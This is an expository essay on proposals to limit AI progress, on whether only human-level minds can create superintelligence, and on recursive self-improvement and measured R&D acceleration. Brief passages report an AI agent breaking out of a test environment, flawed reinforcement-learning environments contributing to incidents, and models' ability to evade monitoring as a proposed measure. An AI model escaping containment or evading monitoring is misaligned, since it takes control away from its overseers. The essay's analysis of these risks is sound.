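Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss alone is a bad basis for a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

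| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

His other two objections are about how companies would react. A developer could change its training methods, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. And if a limit applied only to the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

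Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Evading monitoring seems the most relevant to control, because a model could become harder to supervise without becoming generally more intelligent. Mowshowitz had also thought of loss as one measure among several. In his Don't Worry About the Vase post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he calls it a good candidate and thanks OpenAI for releasing figures that its competitors can use.

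Others doubt that there would be a real limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is understandable because the limits can rise and the post doesn't say where the first one should be. Constantin adds that the post doesn't say who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. According to Newton, no single company or country could impose such a limit, and the means of enforcing it don't exist yet.

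Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of one of the biggest AI companies complains about the speed of AI. That is a fair criticism of Altman's position, but companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment. Landymore also reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Companies can take steps like these without agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

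Even a well-enforced limit on perplexity would not restrict how fast a model runs or how many copies of it run at once. A developer could run a million copies of a model just inside the limit, and together they might plan better than any human organisation. Newton mentions more direct restrictions, such as limits on how much computing power a system can use or how many copies of itself it can run.

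## Whether only a human-level mind could create a superintelligence

A limit on AI has to apply to everyone who could build a system that exceeds it. So far that means people, because nothing less able than a person has ever built an AI. The creator claim is that only a mind of at least human level could create a superintelligence. The material claim is that its makers would also have to build it from human minds or what those minds produced, such as text. Both claims fit the history of AI fairly well, but that doesn't show that AI had to develop this way.

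### The case for the creator claim

The creator claim is at its strongest when it combines three observations:

- Less able minds fail at the task. No dog could design a human or a computer, however long it tried.
- Designing something seems to require understanding it. An engineer who didn't know how bridges carry weight couldn't design one that stayed up.
- The only known makers of AI are humans.

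The observation that humans are the only known makers of AI adds the least support to the claim that only a human-level mind could create a superintelligence. Humans are also the only known makers of bicycles, and because we have only one technological species to study, we can't tell which human abilities the work required.

The point about understanding is more serious, but it may rule out human creators as well. Yampolskiy notes that people can read their own DNA, which is a kind of source code, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He thinks it isn't obvious how far above human ability an AI would have to be to understand itself. If creating a mind required fully understanding it, perhaps nobody could create a superintelligence.

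### Whether an effect can surpass its cause

The claim that only a human-level mind could create a superintelligence resembles a principle René Descartes stated in 1641, that a total cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. He used this principle to argue that God exists. He had an idea of an infinite being, and he thought a finite mind could not have produced that idea by itself.

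If we replace "reality" with "intelligence", the principle requires a creator to be at least as intelligent as whatever it creates. That rules out both dogs and people as creators of a superintelligence. Anyone who believes the creator claim needs a principle under which people, but not dogs, could create something more intelligent than themselves.

Descartes's own version doesn't rule out either, because he ranked things by their level of reality, not by intelligence. He recognised three levels: properties such as shape, finite things, and an infinite being. A superintelligence would be a finite thing, on the same level as a person or a stone.

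In an objection that Descartes published with his book, critics said that sun, rain and earth have no life but seem to produce flies and plants. Descartes answered that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks. He added that if these animals did have such a perfection, sun, rain and earth could not be their total cause. That addition would protect the principle from any counterexample, because we can always add something to the list of causes. The total cause of an AI includes its data, its computers and several centuries of mathematics, so we can't use the principle to work out how intelligent any particular creator has to be.

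Some programs have also surpassed their makers. In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described an argument that comes closer to supporting the creator claim. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it as well as instructions for building it, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But he also pointed out that living things copy themselves, and that over time some have had descendants far more complicated than they were.

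Von Neumann showed how a machine could avoid this decline. In outline, it has three working parts:

1. A builder reads a description and assembles whatever it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the new copy of the description into the new machine.

If the description covers these three parts, the machine reproduces itself. The copier duplicates the description, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. A random change to the description can produce a different machine, which passes the change on, and some changes make the machine more complex.

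Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines more complex than themselves, a process that can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and admitted that nobody knew how to measure this kind of complexity.

Whatever the exact figure, bacteria are above the threshold. In 2016, researchers made one that could reproduce with only 473 genes and about 531,000 letters of DNA, compared with about 3 billion letters in a human genome. So von Neumann's threshold is far below human level. Only things above it can have more complex descendants, and some of those descendants took billions of years to appear. There could still be a much higher threshold for creating a more intelligent mind on purpose, and we can't work out from his argument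 where it would be.

### Evolution as a creator

Evolution made human minds without having a mind. Chalmers used this to argue that engineers should be able to make human-level AI, and it also counts against the idea that only an intelligent being can create intelligence.

Evolution has made human-level minds but has never directly made a superintelligence, so it does not refute the claim that only a human-level mind could create one. It does refute one of the main reasons for believing that claim, that nothing could produce a mind without understanding it. A defender of the claim would have to explain why a process with no understanding could produce human minds but could not produce more intelligent ones.

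Another answer is that evolution was lucky. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. We would still find ourselves on one of those planets. Chalmers came to rely less on the evolutionary argument partly for this reason. Shulman and Bostrom think other evidence can answer this objection wholly or partly, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

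Whether success would depend on luck matters a great deal for Chalmers's argument, which is about what engineers can expect to achieve. It matters less here, because the question is whether a superintelligence could be created without a human-level mind at all. Similarly, a lottery winner shows that it's possible to become rich without any business sense, even though playing the lottery is a bad way to try.

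Evolution also needed an enormous amount of trial and error. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what it would cost to repeat this on computers in a single year. They assume that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, and that nervous systems have existed for about a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, so the computer would need

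10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷

operations per second. Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending mainly on how detailed the neurons are. The most powerful supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. The estimate also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as competition between immune systems and parasites. The same fatal mutations also kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 would reduce 10³⁷ to 10¹², which a laptop could handle, while saving only 5 would leave 10³², far beyond any existing computer.

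AI developers have already made a lot of progress with far less computation. A year at 10³⁷ operations per second comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. By common estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used around 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, roughly a billion billion times fewer. But those runs used human text, so the models could start from a great deal that evolution and culture had already discovered.

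The claim that only a human-level mind could create a superintelligence can therefore be true only of deliberate creation on a human timescale. Even in that case, the makers don't need to understand everything they make.

### Making what nobody could design

Engineers don't write a modern AI's abilities into its program. They train a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, by gradient descent:

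1. The network makes a prediction with its current weights.
2. A program measures the error.
3. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller.
4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new data.

If *L* is the error and *w* is a weight, each step replaces *w* with

*w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

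where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The same rule can train a network to play Go or translate French. Engineers choose the network, the data and the measure of error, but they don't specify how the network should do the task, and often they couldn't.

Go is a good example. Chess programmers had long used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to judge positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, explains that no scientist could find successful heuristics for Go because the game is so subtle. Programs had to learn to judge positions themselves, first from databases of games and later by playing.

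Someone who accepts this can still say that the engineers understood the training process. Understanding that process is a more plausible requirement, and dogs clearly don't meet it. But we don't know how far below human level a mind could be and still set up a working learning process. An evolutionary search might require even less understanding, although it would probably take much more computation.

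Human-level intelligence isn't enough by itself to create a superintelligence. AI came from a society that had accumulated mathematics, chip factories and many other things that no individual fully understands, so the intelligence of an individual mind may be the wrong thing to measure.

### How complex a creator has to be

One version of the creator claim does have a mathematical proof behind it. Recall that K measures complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. For any program and any data it uses,

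K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(data) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the program and the data can produce the output by running one on the other, so together they already are a description of it.

A simple machine can't produce a highly complex one from nothing. If a superintelligence had to have a complexity of 10 billion bits, a creator with only 1 million bits would have to get almost all of those bits from somewhere else. But it could do this without being intelligent. A microphone next to a waterfall can record 10 billion bits of noise within a few hours. Most of that noise would be useless, because complexity is very different from intelligence. The results of a trillion coin tosses, for example, are more complex than any book but contain no knowledge.

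A very skilled system can also be very simple. The following program plays perfect chess, if we assume that the rules eventually end every game:

1. If the game is over, give the position a value of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player whose turn it would be.
2. Otherwise, use these same steps to find the value of every position that one move can lead to, and reverse its sign, because it will then be the opponent's turn.
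3. Choose the move with the highest value.

In symbols, the value of a position *s* is

*V*(*s*) = max(−*V*(*s*′)),

where *s*′ ranges over the positions that one move can reach. With the rules of chess included, the program would fit on a few pages. A beginner at chess could write it, and no player of any intelligence could ever beat it.

The program needs almost no knowledge because it uses computation instead. *Learning to Play* gives the number of chess positions as about 10⁴⁷, which is far smaller than the number of possible games because many games pass through the same positions. Even a computer that stored its results and processed 10¹⁸ positions per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to get through them all, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*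 that real game-playing machines work more like human experts, who judge positions without following every line to the end.

A creator's complexity doesn't limit the skill of what it creates, at least for a single task with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a program needs shortcuts, which may take many more bits to describe.

### Why general ability takes complexity

A superintelligence would have to do more than play one game. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a predictor must be complex to learn a broad range of sequences, even with unlimited computing power. His predictors see a sequence one bit at a time and guess the next bit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

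Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and then continues with zeros forever. But for every predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. It will be wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

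We can find such a sequence for any predictor by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. The program that does this is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of *n* bits must therefore fail on some sequence with a complexity of about *n* or less. It follows that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must itself satisfy

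K(predictor) ≥ *n* − *c*.

More data and computing time make no difference. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above *n* is enough.

Legg's theorem is consistent with the chess program's success because chess has fixed rules that don't change to defeat the player. The theorem covers every sequence up to a certain complexity, including ones constructed only to make a particular predictor fail. A system could probably be superintelligent without being able to predict many of those.

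Together with the bound on a program's output, the theorem implies that a simple creator can't produce a predictor of that generality just by computing for longer. It needs complex information from outside, and random noise is unlikely to be the right kind. But people face the same restriction, and neither result sets a threshold at human level. The human genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, and the rest of the information in a brain comes from experience or chance.

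Legg's other main result is that beyond a moderate level of complexity, a mathematician working from a fixed set of axioms can't prove which algorithms are powerful predictors, even though such predictors exist. This follows from a form of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and it makes it harder to understand a mind before building it. A training process might still find such a predictor, even if no one could prove how powerful it was.

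Trained systems get most of their complexity from outside. A language model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, while a few thousand lines of code might be enough to train it. Most of the information in such a model comes from human writing. According to the material claim, something like this is unavoidable.

### Learning Go without human games

The original AlphaGo fits the material claim. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), it began by studying 30 million moves by expert human players and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, a later version, AlphaGo Lee, defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

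Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and made random moves. It learned as follows:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability *p*, and estimates the likely result as a number *v* between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win.
2. A search uses these guesses to explore promising lines of play. After 1,600 simulations, it gives each move a new probability π, which is usually a better guide than *p*.
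3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the result *z*, which is 1 or −1.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.

Apart from a term that discourages large weights, the error to reduce is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*.

For example, if the network's estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part of the error is 0.64. Raising the estimate to 0.4 would reduce it to 0.36. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network something better to imitate. The program can improve without a stronger teacher because it plays slightly better by looking ahead than by using the network alone.

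AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for months. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to 0. DeepMind (2017) explained that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues tested the value of human examples more directly by training another network with the same design to predict experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers had warned that human data might impose a ceiling on a system that learns from it, much like the abstraction barrier some people expect for language models.

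The self-taught program also learned in a different order from people. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. It later rediscovered standard human corner sequences, and then played new ones more often. But it took a long time to learn ladders, a simple pattern of repeated threats that is one of the first things human players learn.

### From Go to chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A separate copy was trained for each game, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate self-play games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program,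 Elmo, in under two.

The table gives the results of 100-game matches played after training ended. AlphaGo Master, one of the opponents, had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

| Program and opponent | Training | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Lee | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero against AlphaGo Master | 40 days, 29 million games | 89 | 0 | 11 |
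| AlphaZero against Stockfish, at chess | 9 hours, 44 million games | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero against Elmo, at shogi | 12 hours, 24 million games | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, at Go | 34 hours, 21 million games | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Supporters of Stockfish complained that the match settings, including the fixed minute per move and the small amount of memory, held it back. DeepMind later reported a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

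AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, because its network was better at choosing which ones to examine. Its 44 million practice games added almost no information in the sense of the complexity bound, since a short program could generate them from the rules and a source of random numbers. The network's good judgement came from the computation that the games added.

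These results refute the material claim for board games, but not the creator claim, because people invented the training method, gave AlphaZero a network suited to a grid, and programmed it with the exact rules.

### Why rules make learning easier

Exact rules are a bigger advantage than they may seem. They let AlphaZero work out what would happen after any move without making it in the real world. AlphaZero could also use them to determine who had won, so it never needed a person to judge its play. Because it always played against itself, the games were never too hard or too easy to learn from.

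The rules also made practice fast. In chess, AlphaZero played about 1,360 games per second during its nine hours of training. Learning medicine the same way would require a perfect simulation of the human body, which nobody has. Without one, a single trial of a treatment can take years, and doctors may disagree about whether the result was good.

DeepMind's later program MuZero relied less than AlphaZero on being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without using the rules to plan ahead, because it learned its own model of what would follow from each move. But it still practised in a simulator that applied the rules and determined the winner.

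### Language models without human examples

Some tasks outside games have a similar advantage, because a computer can check the answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason by attempting problems and receiving a reward when its final answer was right. This stage of its training included no human examples of how to reason through the problems. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. People had still written the problems and supplied the correct answers.

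Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human problems too in *Absolute Zero* (2025). Their model invented short programming puzzles and then tried to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. If the model solved a puzzle in a fraction *r* of its attempts, the reward for inventing it was

1 − *r*,

except that puzzles it always or never solved earned nothing. A puzzle it solved a quarter of the time therefore earned 0.75. This pushed the model to set itself problems that were hard but possible. On average, it did slightly better on coding and mathematics tests than similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

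Both models had learned from a vast amount of human text before this training began, so they are much weaker evidence against the material claim than AlphaZero is. They show that a model can improve without further human examples once it has a good start.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem pre-trained models on the output of randomly chosen computations instead of text. This output contains many kinds of pattern but no information about the world. The models could then pick up some patterns in real data without further training, and they learned faster when he trained them on it. This is promising, but finding patterns in text is still a long way from doing a scientist's job.

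Genewein and colleagues think AI's own experience may make up for a shortage of human text, and they find it plausible that models already help make better training data for their successors. If this works for most tasks, human text may turn out to have been a shortcut. It contains the results of a great many observations and experiments, and a machine without it would have to repeat many of them, which could take a very long time.

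A small part of the material claim is almost certainly true. No machine could speak French without some information about French, and a system that is better than people at nearly all the tasks they care about must know a lot about people. But it could acquire this knowledge late, as an adult learns a foreign language, and its ability to reason wouldn't have to come from human text.

### Starting from a human brain

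The most literal way to build a superintelligence from a human mind would be to scan a brain, simulate it on a computer and then improve the simulation. Hutter lists this among the main routes to an intelligence explosion. He suggests picturing the start of the process as a virtual world inhabited by simulated people.

Brain emulation is attractive because the brain is the only design we know can produce human-level intelligence. Engineers could copy it without understanding how it thinks, just as someone can photocopy a book in a language they don't read. As Chalmers points out, making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent than the original. But simulated researchers could run faster than living ones, work in large groups and try out changes to their own brains, so they might find a better design sooner than we would.

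Copying a human brain is very difficult, though. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. Meanwhile, language models have reached expert level at many tasks without anyone copying a brain.

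Even if brain simulation succeeded, it would show only that human minds are one possible starting material, not that they are the only one, which is the material claim. Hutter also doubts that the human part would stay important for long. He argues that drugs and genetic engineering probably can't improve a biological brain enough, and that if people connected their brains to computers, the artificial part would do most of the improving and eventually make the biological part unnecessary.

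## How capable an AI must be before it can improve itself

Simulated people could take over AI research as soon as they existed, because they could do everything a human researcher can. An AI that isn't copied from a brain may be good at some parts of that work long before it is any good at others. The threshold claim is that such an AI can sustain its own improvement only once it reaches human level. The passage claim is that a system must match humans in every field before it can far exceed them overall.

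### Why the start was set at human level

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already surpasses people at designing machines. The argument shows that such a machine would be enough to start the explosion, but not that a less capable one would fail to start it.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2012), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, treat human-level intelligence as a requirement for self-improvement. They argue that an AI must understand its own design before it can improve it, and that not every human-level system would. A system that could run a household might count as generally intelligent but still be useless in an AI laboratory. Until an AI can work in such a laboratory, they expect ordinary growth, because the speed of human thought would still limit progress.

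*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* criticises a common argument that people will eventually build an AI slightly better than they are at designing AI, which should then be able to design one better than itself, and so on. The essay objects that each further improvement may take more effort than the last. The argument also leaves out systems that are worse than their designers at designing AI. Such a system can still help them, and if it helps enough, the next system will arrive sooner and help more.

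Around 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a different requirement in his early work on "seed AI", a system built from the start to understand, modify and improve itself. It had to understand its own code and what each part was for, but it didn't have to match people at everything. He suggested giving it something like a sense for code, as people have a sense of sight. Human programmers would do most of the work at first and less as the system improved.

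Modern AI doesn't fit this picture very well, since its abilities are stored in billions of trained weights that nobody can read like a program. When AI improves AI today, it mostly does the work of human researchers, such as writing training code and running experiments, and the result is a new model. But Yudkowsky was right to ask about specific abilities instead of a general level. AlphaZero began with random moves and became better than any person at chess, so at least within one game with exact rules, improvement can start far below human level. AlphaZero never improved its own training method, though, as recursive self-improvement would require.

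### All human abilities, or only a researcher's

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that an AI could improve itself once it could do machine learning research on a computer, even if it couldn't do physical tasks. A leading laboratory has a few hundred researchers and engineers, and Aschenbrenner imagines more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient each year, or half an order of magnitude. If automated researchers made ten years of that progress in one year, efficiency would rise by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold.

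An AI that can do AI research needs far fewer abilities than human-level AI, which has to match a typical person on most cognitive tasks, but it needs some that a typical person lacks. Saying that self-improvement starts at human level could therefore mean that it takes an ordinary person's abilities or a few expert ones, and a machine might have either without the other.

People also disagree about what counts as self-improvement. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, two researchers describe the confusion they found while writing a paper on the subject with other economists. Some people use "recursive self-improvement" whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Others keep the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people. If any feedback counts, the threshold claim is already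 false, because AI that falls short of people in many ways is helping to build its successors. If only fully autonomous improvement counts, the claim is close to true by definition, at least for the abilities that AI research requires. The researchers avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

### When a gain pays for the next one

If people improve an AI by one unit and the better AI then makes further gains on its own, its total improvement depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

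| Size of each gain compared with the last | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

When the ratio in the first column, *g*, is below 1, self-improvement multiplies what people achieved by a total of 1/(1 − *g*) and then fades out. A ratio of 0.5 doubles it and a ratio of 0.99 multiplies it by 100, so self-improvement can have a large effect even if it eventually stops. At a ratio above 1, such as 1.1, it continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

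The ratio for one company can also be misleading. If a gain of 1 at one company leads to a further gain of 0.5 there and 0.3 at each of two rivals that copy the idea, the total further gain is 1.1. The industry could then sustain an acceleration that none of the three companies could sustain alone.

### The growth equation

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and several recent models of self-improvement start from it. In the form Ord gives, it is

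d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

*A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it can do with a given amount of computing. The left-hand side is how fast *A* is rising, and each term on the right has a simple origin:

- *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is.
- λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
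- β is above 0 when ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of *A* makes the percentage growth rate about 19% lower, unless more researchers join.

Now let AI do all the research. Labour becomes *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power available, so more efficient AI means more researchers. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

Growth is exponential if λ equals β, which makes the exponent 1, faster if λ is larger, and slower if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 23%. Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence as such. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

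Human level doesn't appear anywhere in the condition that λ must be larger than β. It enters earlier, with the assumption that AI can do the whole job. To see what happens before then, we can let people and AI work side by side, with AI doing a fraction *s* of the research. If their work simply adds up, growth accelerates when

*s* × λ > β.

With the same numbers, AI has to do more than half of the work. A few brilliant systems could do this, or a huge number of mediocre ones. If β is larger than λ, growth won't keep accelerating however intelligent the researchers are, unless their intelligence changes λ or β.

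The best case for the threshold claim is that the steps AI can't do limit how fast research can go. Suppose that research has ten equally long steps and AI can do nine of them instantly. The tenth still takes a person as long as before, so research becomes ten times as fast and then gets no faster, however good AI becomes at the other nine. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to be able to do every essential step, so a more defensible threshold is competence at the part of AI research that is hardest to automate. Even that is not quite human level, because an AI that is worse than a person but much cheaper can sometimes do the job by making many attempts, if something can pick out the good ones.

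### How long each cycle takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each round of self-improvement takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement for whether growth can approach infinity at a fixed date, as some continuous models predict. If every round takes at least a month, there are only finitely many rounds before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be extremely fast, but it can't become infinite by that date.

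In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how AI researchers could accelerate their own improvement. Suppose they take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the acceleration ends after the fourth doubling. From then on, speed grows exponentially, increasing 16-fold every year.

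Ord thinks each cycle of self-improvement probably has a minimum length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and instructions) in seconds, but those improvements probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. He describes a possible intelligence explosion in which growth speeds up as machines replace people, becomes exponential at a faster rate than before once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

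Shorter cycles make progress much faster even if the shape of growth stays the same. An AI that gains 10% per cycle improves about threefold in a year of monthly cycles and 142-fold in a year of weekly ones. Ord also warns that a tenfold speed-up alone would bring a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without runaway growth.

Ord concludes that a short record of growth can neither confirm a coming explosion nor rule it out, because whether growth runs away depends on how the process behaves at every level of ability, including levels no system has reached. Growth can keep accelerating without running away. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as exp(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date. Slow growth now might also pick up later. Ord counts accelerating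 returns as some evidence for an explosion, but real measurements are rough, and a small error can completely change the forecast when growth is near the line between running away and not.

### How much AI research AI now does

In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). That doesn't mean AI does 80% of the research. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI reduced that time to nothing, they would finish their projects only twice as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, analyses how much Anthropic's extra code has sped up its research, and notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One objection in the discussion is that faster coding lets people test more ideas without making the ideas any better. So it also matters whether AI can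 choose which ideas to test, which the amount of merged code doesn't measure.

METR looked for the combined effect inside a company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this:

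| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's index of overall ability | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

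Anthropic had been more cautious in public, reporting in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

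In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts, nostalgebraist (2024) explains METR's finding differently. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through problems before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly about a year later, perhaps because it got the same one-off benefit then. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that progress across the industry sped up by about 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas it should keep rising as the models improve if AI assistance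 is the main cause.

### A steeper fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, the measure on which it bases its proposed limit on AI, goes back further. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the first stage of training as building a compressor for a very large body of data, and thinks that getting better at this compression is the key to progress in AI. OpenAI measures the loss on text from its own codebase that the models haven't seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Perplexity expresses the same uncertainty as a number of equally likely options at each step, and it fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between the first and last of these models.

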